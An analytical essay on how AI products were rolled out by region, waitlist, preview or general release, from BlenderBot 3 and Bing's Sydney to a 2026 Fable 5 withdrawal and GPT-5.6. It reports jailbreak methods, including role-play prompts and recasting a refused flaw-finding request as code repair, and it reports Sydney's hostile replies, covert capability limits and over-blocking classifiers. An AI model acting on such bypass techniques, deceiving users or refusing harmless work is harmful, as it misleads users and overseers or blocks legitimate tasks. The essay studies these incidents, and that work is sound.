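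Meta later paid reviewers to judge samples of the conversations, as Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report. Their results are very different from the users' own reports:

| Period | Chatbot messages | Who judged them | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with adverts | 9,197 | Users | 0.16% |
| First days after launch | 260,000 | Users | 0.11% |
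| 5 August to 17 November | 2.8 million | Users | 0.10% |
| 5 August to 17 November | A sample | Paid reviewers | 1.1% |

The small trial predicted the later rate of complaints fairly well, but complaints captured only about a tenth of the problem. The gap was widest in conversations that Meta classed as adversarial because its safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Someone trying to get an offensive reply has little reason to complain about it. These conversations made up 26% of the total, although all users had agreed not to provoke the bot on purpose. Reviewers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages in them inappropriate, while users flagged only 0.1%.

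Complaints were also often wrong. Reviewers judged that 46% of the replies users had flagged as inappropriate were good. A developer that relies on complaints from its first region therefore also needs to check a random sample of conversations.

Meta trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the conversations, and the share of replies that evaluators rated as good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. But limiting the website to one country did not keep the problems there. Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that some of the chatbot's replies were antisemitic or expressed doubt about who was president. Meta had also published the weights of the two smaller versions, so people in other countries could run them.

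### Bing's chatbot in India

Microsoft's test abroad lasted much longer. The company says it began testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models than the one behind the Bing chatbot it launched in February 2023.

On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the Sydney bot had become rude when she compared it with a robot called Sofia. When she warned that she might report it, it replied that no one would listen to her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). The thread also quotes the bot as saying, "I do not learn or change from your feedback." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) dates the thread to a week before ChatGPT came out.

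Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that the customer service representative answering posts did not seem to know what the bot was and asked whether this was "a Bing issue". Fortune could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, but they closely resemble the ones that alarmed journalists three months later.

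Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for its web services, said Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "no one complaining", then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. According to a Bloomberg report in The Star (2023), Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix such replies. Different teams may have known different things. The fault was still there when Microsoft opened the preview to testers in more than 169 countries.

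Ordinary users in India had apparently already discovered such conversations by February, when Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said they "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right about the lab, but the regional test exposed the fault and Microsoft failed to act on it, much as it had overlooked a tester's report of deleted files before the Windows 10 update of October 2018. A regional test does little good if the people who read the complaints don't know the product exists.

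### Bard and the European Union

Google opened its chatbot Bard in three steps in 2023:

| Date | Where | Languages | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | United States and United Kingdom | English | Yes |
| 10 May | Over 180 countries and territories, but not Canada or the EU | Japanese and Korean added | No |
| 13 July | EU and Brazil added | Over 40 | No |

Google said it limited Bard's first release so that it could test the system. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) call feedback from more people "the next critical step" in improving Bard. Google also limited the number of exchanges in a conversation.

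Seven weeks later, Hsiao (2023) announced in *What's ahead for Bard* that Bard was expanding to 180 countries and had recently moved to PaLM 2, a far more capable model. Most of the feedback from Britain and America was therefore about a model that users in the new countries never received. That feedback could still show Google which features people wanted, but it was weaker evidence of how often the new model would give a harmful answer.

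OnMSFT's *Google Opens Up Bard to More People, Adds New Features* reports that Google's product director said the company was adding languages to Bard separately as a precaution. Yet in July, Google went from three languages to more than 40 at once. It may have tested each one privately first, but releasing them together gave it no chance to learn from the public release of one before adding the next.

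Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU in June but delayed it because Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that the company had not supplied enough information about privacy (Gizmodo's *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns*). The Commission supervises Google because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. It confirmed to TNW that Google had made a number of changes by July, particularly to the control users had over their data (*Google Bard is now available in the EU*, 2023).

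In Britain, Google released Bard before the data protection regulator asked its questions. British users had had access for 12 weeks when the regulator wrote to Google on 15 June, asking how many complaints it had received about Bard and whether it had assessed how likely children were to use it (ICO, 2023). Europeans got Bard 16 weeks after the British, once a regulator had asked its questions. The delay did not settle everything, since the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into PaLM 2 in September 2024, as ABC News' *Google's AI model faces European Union scrutiny from privacy watchdog* reports.

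### Sora 2 and Japan

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. The app was available by invitation in the United States and Canada, and OpenAI had given it to all its staff a week earlier. OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), says the invitations were meant to ensure that people joined with their friends, while the *Sora 2 system card* describes them as part of learning from gradual use. In the launch post, OpenAI gives no reason for choosing these two countries and promises to add others quickly.

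The first serious objection from a government came from Japan. Users had filled the app with Japanese anime characters, and on 6 October, six days after the launch, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement (Adnkronos, *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues*, 2025). The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said the government wanted OpenAI to get permission before using characters, instead of leaving rights holders to object afterwards (The Japan Times, 2025). On 27 October CODA, a group representing Japanese rights holders, wrote to OpenAI that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works (CODA, 2025).

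OpenAI could limit who made videos with Sora, but those videos could harm people anywhere. Users could copy a Japanese studio's characters even if the studio had no account. OpenAI could have foreseen this problem without a launch, because anime is also popular in North America. By 4 November the app was available in Japan, still by invitation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025). OpenAI ended the Sora product in April 2026.

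### What carries over to the next region

A fault found in one region is likely to exist in others that use the same model and language. The hostile replies in India were a good warning for the United States. A trouble-free release in one region is much weaker evidence that a system will be safe in others, as Microsoft found when it followed XiaoIce with Tay.

Developers can correct for some differences in how people behave. For BlenderBot 3, let a be the share of the bot's messages that came in adversarial conversations. Using the reviewers' figures, the overall rate of inappropriate messages is

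a × 2.4% + (1 − a) × 0.59%

In the United States, *a* was 29%, which gives the observed 1.1%. The formula predicts about 0.8% for a country where *a* was 10%, and about 1.5% where it was 50%. This assumes that trolls use equally effective tricks in each country and that the filters work equally well against them.

The correction fails for a new language. American conversations in English don't show how BlenderBot 3 would answer in Hindi, so there is no rate to put into the formula. Safety filters may miss insults in a language that was rare in their training data, and the developer may have no reviewers who can read the answers. Legal conclusions carry over even less, because the same video or stored conversation can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

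A developer can get some of this evidence by recruiting testers abroad. Before releasing the first version of Sora in December 2024, OpenAI had outside testers in nine countries try more than 15,000 generations, according to its *Sora system card*. These testers could look for problems specific to their own countries before the public encountered them. Nine countries is a small sample, and a few testers can't show how common a problem will be.

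### How well a border holds

Online services usually estimate a user's location from their internet address. A virtual private network (VPN) hides this address by routing the connection through a server in another country. A developer can also check the country of a phone number, payment card or app-store account, but people can borrow or buy these.

People who use a VPN to get around a regional restriction are not typical users. Suppose a service has 1 million users in its launch region, of whom 1,000 want to misuse it, and 10,000 people abroad also want to misuse it. If half of those abroad use a VPN, the number of attackers rises from 1,000 to 6,000, while the total number of users rises by only 0.5%. The restriction still keeps out most ordinary foreign users, which limits accidental harm, but the developer can't assume that it reduces attacks in the same proportion. Attacks made through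 a VPN would also appear in the developer's data as local behaviour.

Invitations don't add much protection if people can pass them on. Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real* reports that each person admitted to Sora 2 could invite four others. If everyone used all four, 1,000 initial users would bring in more than a million new ones in the fifth round of invitations. On launch day, TestingCatalog (2025) started a public chain on Telegram where strangers could share invitations. The app reached the top of Apple's US chart while it was still invitation-only, according to BGR's *You Can Use OpenAI's Sora 2 On Your iPhone Right Now*.

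A country restriction that some people get around can still be good enough legally if the regulator mainly wants the company not to offer its service there. It is much less adequate if a few determined people could use the system to do serious damage.

### Who bears the risk of going first

Critics can object that a regional launch makes one population bear the risks of testing a product for everyone else. Microsoft's early tests of the Bing chatbot in India are an example. Microsoft did not at first disclose them, and other countries did not benefit from what users there went through.

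Defenders of regional launches can reply that every first audience takes this risk, whether employees, beta users or a whole country. BlenderBot 3, Bard and Sora 2 all opened first in the United States, so companies do not always start in poorer countries. People who have to wait also lose something if the product is useful.

This is a good reply to the complaint that someone had to go first, but it doesn't excuse treating the first users badly. Meta told BlenderBot 3's users that it was a research system that could make offensive or untrue statements, required them to agree to its terms, and let them keep their conversations out of the research data. There is no evidence that Microsoft chose India because complaints there would attract less attention, and India's many English speakers are a more ordinary explanation. But a company that did choose a region for that reason would avoid the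 feedback that makes a test useful.

Consent from the first users also doesn't protect anyone else. Japanese artists, for example, had not agreed to take part in a North American trial of Sora 2. OpenAI could have protected them better by asking rights holders for consent before the launch than by launching in a different country.

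## Releasing to everyone

In a general release, the developer stops choosing its users and gives the system to anyone who signs up or pays, including people whom a waitlist or vetting form had kept out. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, but they also defend it on safety grounds. Under the policy of iterative deployment, a company releases successive systems publicly and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it described the release as the latest step in this policy.

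### The argument for iterative deployment

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a system.
2. Real use reveals what the developer missed.
3. At the present level of ability, any harm is small and reversible.
4. The developer will act on what it learns.

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that even extensive testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. Its experience with GPT-3 supports this. The company had expected political disinformation but often found other abuse, such as spam for dubious medical products.

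Critics can answer that outsiders often did foresee the problem. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender warned in *Situating Search* (2022) that people would struggle to judge answers from a search engine built on a language model, two years before Google put such answers at the top of its results. Defenders of early release can reply that an engineer can't tell from a general warning which answers will be wrong. That is true, but a developer that knows what kind of fault to expect can pay people to look for examples before the launch.

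Real use reveals faults only if somebody notices them. Users of BlenderBot 3 reported only about a tenth of its inappropriate messages. Harms that develop slowly are even harder to notice. In August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company that month. A closed beta would probably have revealed even less about such conversations, so these cases are a reason to study how people use a released system instead of relying on their complaints.

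In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He also accepted that the dangers of deployment could one day outweigh the benefits, and said OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that trial and error cannot work for a sufficiently dangerous system, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

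OpenAI's answer, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), is that AI will improve through a continuous series of systems, so each release prepares people for one that is only somewhat more capable. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 and later left the company, objected that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. He feared that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's answer also depends on each system being only somewhat more capable than the last, but Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was far better at writing exploits than Anthropic's earlier models.

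Even a harm that is rare for each user can be large in total. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. A small fault in how ChatGPT answers them could matter a great deal, even if ChatGPT caused none of their distress.

On whether companies act on the lessons, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In its defence, OpenAI can point to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days, and to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released. Bad publicity gives companies a much stronger reason to fix embarrassing faults quickly than to fix harmful faults that few people hear about.

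Even if all four premises are true, they only support releasing a system to enough people to learn from, which need not be everyone. In the earlier worked example, a release to 1% of traffic revealed the fault within hours and caused about a hundredth as many cases as a full release. A general release has to be justified by what a smaller one can't provide, mainly evidence about very rare faults and about attackers who wouldn't bother with a small product.

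### Four launches from 2022 to 2024

| Launch | Testing beforehand | What the public found | How soon | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica (Meta), 15 November 2022 | Standard tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness | Authoritative nonsense and invented references | Within a day or two | Meta closed the demo on the third day |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), 30 November 2022 | Red teaming and early use by trusted people | Jailbreaks and convincing wrong answers | Within a day or two | OpenAI kept it running and updated the model |
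| Bing's chatbot (Microsoft), 7 February 2023 | Red teaming and regional tests, including in India | Hostile and manipulative replies, mostly in long chats | Within about a week | Microsoft limited chats to five turns on 17 February |
| AI Overviews (Google), 14 May 2024 | A year of opt-in use, red teaming and tests on some search traffic | Absurd and sometimes dangerous advice | Within about ten days | Google announced more than a dozen changes on 30 May |

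Meta trained Galactica, a language model, on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other sources, and presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. People soon got it to write about the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about his own field and said its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

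Meta could have foreseen all of this, because its own website warned that the model could make things up. Ross Taylor, one of the model's creators, wrote a year later that the team had wanted to see what scientific questions people would ask. He said they had been overstretched and had released a base model (one trained only to continue text) without checks. A closed beta with 50 scientists would have answered the team's question and probably revealed the same fault. Meta instead opened the demo to everyone and attracted so much criticism that it stopped collecting questions after three days. The model stayed public because Meta left the weights available for download.

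ChatGPT came out two weeks later and also invented facts and references. But OpenAI had trained it with human feedback to hold a conversation and refuse some requests, and had not advertised it as a source of scientific knowledge. People got around its refusals almost immediately by asking it to play a role or write a scene. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their methods in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022). OpenAI had done its own red teaming but still learned a lot about jailbreaks that week.

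The audience was also far larger than OpenAI had planned for. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, although developers had been able to use similar models through OpenAI's API for months. The simple chat window attracted people who would never have used an API. Because OpenAI didn't expect so many users, it can't have weighed the risks of releasing to them very carefully. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

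Some of the burden fell on people who had not chosen to take part. On 5 December Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because its volunteers could not keep up with the number that looked good but were wrong. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active in a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug, but could not undo the disclosure.

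Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot through a waitlist, so the release was technically a closed beta, though a very large one. More than a million people joined the list in two days. On 14 February 2023, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft wrote the next day that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that only real use could improve a product like this. By 17 February, Microsoft had limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day.

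The limit was a good response because Microsoft could apply it before understanding the fault, and because it affected few people. According to Microsoft, most users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. User ratings had been little help, since 71% of ratings of the chatbot's answers were positive. A user in India had already reported similar hostility three months earlier, so the public launch mainly brought the fault to the attention of people at Microsoft who could act.

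Google's AI Overviews is the best of the four cases for releasing to everyone. The feature writes a summary above the search results. Google had offered it to volunteers since May 2023 and said people had used it billions of times. Soon after Google turned it on for everyone in the United States, its summaries included advice to put glue on pizza, apparently taken from an old Reddit joke, and to eat at least one small rock a day, taken from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

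In *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024), Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread. Google then limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and showed the feature less often for nonsensical questions. Reid also pointed out that some of the screenshots were fake, and that fewer than 1 in 7 million queries with an AI Overview broke Google's content policies. That figure doesn't include answers that were wrong but broke no content policy.

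Volunteers had used the feature billions of times, but this had apparently not prepared Google for those ten days. The most likely reason is that people using an experimental feature mostly had ordinary questions and forgave strange answers, whereas after the launch many people looked for the funniest mistake they could find. Google could have attracted such people while the feature was still optional by offering a prize for the worst answer.

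### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is a harder test of the argument, because the model was much more dangerous without its safeguards and the company had tried much harder to break it first. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks argued for general access in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, saying that a capability held by 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", while general access lets all defenders work at the speed of their attackers. Anthropic also expected to learn from the release. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first and that the company would improve them after launch (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

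In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. Outside testers in a bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to Anthropic. Hired red teams also failed to find one on long tasks. Another partner tried harmful requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial round of testing.

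AISI's result deserved more weight than the bounty's. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success imply that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least about 333 hours of work on average. A thousand members of the public could do that much work in 20 minutes each. They would be less skilled than bounty hunters on average, but the bounty couldn't show that nobody would find a universal jailbreak after launch.

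Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it wanted to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them on a large scale. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also told the US government about the planned release several times, and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

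### The withdrawal

Fable 5 was available to the public for a little over three days before Anthropic had to withdraw it:

- Wednesday 10 June: Anthropic backed away from hidden limits on some of the model's capabilities, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports.
- Thursday 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and the Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. Amazon had already notified Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*.
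- Friday 12 June: at about 1 p.m. Eastern time, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the model down, a source at the company told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.
- Tuesday 30 June: the government lifted the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

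The US government's order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had designed Fable 5's safeguards around what people asked rather than who they were. A company that knows more about its users can cut off only some of them in an emergency, but it has to collect a lot of personal data to do so.

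Anthropic rolled back the release quickly, less than five hours after the order. It could do so only because the model ran on servers, and its older models remained available. But reversing a release disrupts people who have started to rely on it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared.

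The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations. It is therefore unclear whether the same jailbreak would have led to a withdrawal at another time or for another company.

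### Whether Amazon had the model first

The episode seems to support iterative deployment if Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 only when the public did, because real use would then have revealed in two days something that thousands of hours of testing had missed. If they had access earlier, they were trusted testers whose warning came late.

The researchers appear to have tested Fable 5 after its launch. Herrera and Nolan describe them as testing the "newly released" model that week. Herrera and Nolan also quote an Amazon engineer who said some colleagues were sorry they never got to use the model, so Amazon had not given it to all its staff.

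But Amazon had closer ties to Anthropic than an ordinary member of the public. It had been using Claude Mythos Preview since April as one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. It is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, and it sold Fable 5 through its own cloud service (AWS, 2026). Its security chief later wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon had been working with Anthropic and other Glasswing partners to refine the safeguards for this class of model. The statement doesn't say when that work took place, so some of Amazon's staff may have known about Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

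It is also unclear whether the researchers were testing on their own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico report in which a source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Most likely, a skilled team with two months of access to a similar model examined Fable 5 soon after its release and found a way past its safeguards within about two days. Anthropic could have learned this without releasing the model to hundreds of millions of people, by giving the same team the finished product a week earlier. It would then have had time to discuss the result before anyone depended on the model. The case is better evidence for widening the choice of trusted testers than for a general release.

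### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic and its critics agree on roughly what the Amazon researchers did. When Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in some code, the researchers asked it to repair the code instead, and its repairs revealed the flaws. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic argues that this gave an attacker nothing new. When it repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5. On the night of the withdrawal, Anthropic had already objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

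Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has designed bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the Amazon paper and came to a similar conclusion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the code contained known flaws and flaws the researchers had planted, and that turning the model's answers into working tests took several manual steps. She considers finding, repairing and testing flaws the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Her view should be treated with some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the paper, but CyberScoop reports that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the order.

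The government's supporters focus more on how Anthropic reacted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source at Anthropic said the 90-minute deadline came with no details of the threat. A developer can't easily show that it has dealt with a danger if it doesn't know which danger the government has in mind.

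The evidence supports Anthropic on the flaws in the Amazon report. If a much weaker public model can do the same thing, taking Fable 5 offline doesn't protect anyone from it. The more important question is whether the same rewording would also get Fable 5 to reveal difficult flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The report could not show this because it used easy flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its published account describes only the flaws that Amazon used. The best way to settle the matter would have been to test the technique on a set of hard, unpublished flaws.

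### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company says US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. As before, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

This arrangement is odd for the flaws in the report because Opus 4.8 could find them too, so an attacker whom the classifier stops may get the same answer from the weaker model. The classifier improves security only if it also stops Fable 5 from revealing flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

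The new classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Before the withdrawal, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give a figure for the increase. Even a small increase could affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests use the technique, and the new classifier catches 99 of them but also flags an extra 1% of the harmless requests. It would interrupt about 10,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack it stopped.

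Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This creates what it calls a safety margin, which a jailbreak has to get through before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model, and it believes the jailbreaks reported by the end of June got no further than this margin. Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", which leave flaws in place for attackers to find with other tools.

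Learning from real use thus made Fable 5 stricter, although its users had mostly complained that it was already too strict. False alarms hurt many people a little each, while Anthropic had lost its best product for nearly three weeks because of a single jailbreak report. A developer in that position will tend to block too much, so it needs to measure the harmless work it blocks as carefully as it measures attacks.

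### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four scores:

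| What the score measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two simple prompts are enough |
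| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester has kept it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The scorer adds the four numbers to get a provisional level, which people can then raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick fix. If the capability gain is zero, however, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

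That rule would have decided the Fable 5 case. According to Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique gave no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0, even though it was easy to find and used everyday language. An official who believed that it also worked on difficult flaws would score its capability gain higher, and the other scores would then count too. Both sides would have seen from the scale exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed a test on difficult flaws to settle the disagreement.

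Measuring the gain against other available tools is sensible for a single jailbreak, since attackers can use those tools anyway. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner can detect it. Over time, though, this method gives developers an excuse. Once one company releases a model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak in everyone else's model is rated less severe, even though the total help available to attackers has grown.

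A jailbreak's discoverability score can also rise much faster than a developer can respond. A secret technique scores zero until someone posts it, then gets the full score. Tay's users taught each other how to abuse it within hours. It would be safer for developers to base their response on the score a jailbreak would have if it became public.

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and it has opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks they find in Fable 5. These changes are useful, but the draft scale doesn't specify who should score a jailbreak when the developer and a government disagree. In June, an independent tester with access to both the model and the Amazon report would have been a better judge than either the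 developer, which wanted its product back, or the government, which had presented its evidence only verbally.

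## When a government chooses the first users

American developers mostly chose their own first users until June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to choose their early users together with the government. Later that month, the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations whose names it had first shown to the government.

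### The executive order of 2 June

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified test of hacking ability. On that wording, a model unusually dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

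A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to select "trusted partners" to receive the model early. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that this gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access.

The 30 days come before the developer plans to give the model to those partners, who could then have it for any length of time before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies reportedly feared that this would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. The newspaper reports that OpenAI supported the order, while others attributed the opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks.

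Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. So the order is partly meant to bring these models to defenders sooner.

The process is formally voluntary, because the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. But the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that this provision does not mention export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. The government used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer can therefore decline to take part, but the government might still restrict its model in another way. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company left off a list of trusted partners can't use it to challenge the decision in court.

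### GPT-5.6 Sol

The agencies were still designing the process when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which is Sol. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

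OpenAI started the preview on 26 June. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI also offered the models through its own API and Codex.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing these partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about their participation. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that the government had approved the first customers, and that OpenAI described sharing names with the government and receiving feedback. The difference may be small in practice, because a company that has agreed to take feedback is unlikely to admit a customer the government objects to.

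OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement a "long-term default". It argued that this kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release within weeks. The company treated its participation as voluntary, and Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Still, refusing would have been risky, because the government had just forced a competitor's best product off the market.

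OpenAI widened the preview to other countries on 7 July, as 9to5Mac reports. General release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the terms of general release. People could use the models in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, but OpenAI let only vetted users do the most sensitive hacking and biology work. An ordinary customer could ask Sol to help find a flaw in code, but not to run a large automated search for flaws or combine several exploits. Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. If they blocked a harmless request, a ChatGPT or Codex user could retry it on a weaker model. It is unclear which of these terms, if any, the government had asked for.

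### What the preview found

OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. It seems to have published no results from the partners' use on either point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from 26 June, and the July card both forecast 8.6 breaches of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. OpenAI made this forecast by replaying old ChatGPT conversations, so it could not reflect the preview. The July card's summary adds a point about stricter safeguards but does not credit the partners with prompting them. Early reviewers' public comments mostly praised the model's speed, creativity and mathematics, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026).

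Even a full report from the partners would have been fairly weak evidence. If a safeguard interfered with the work of one organisation in 20, there would be a 36% chance that none of 20 partners ran into the problem. Partners chosen for their trustworthiness are also unlikely to try to misuse the model.

The extra time for testing was probably more useful. Four private red teams had access to the models from 3 June, 23 days before the preview and 36 days before general release. If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, when the preview began, the government's request gave the red teams 13 more days. OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before launch.

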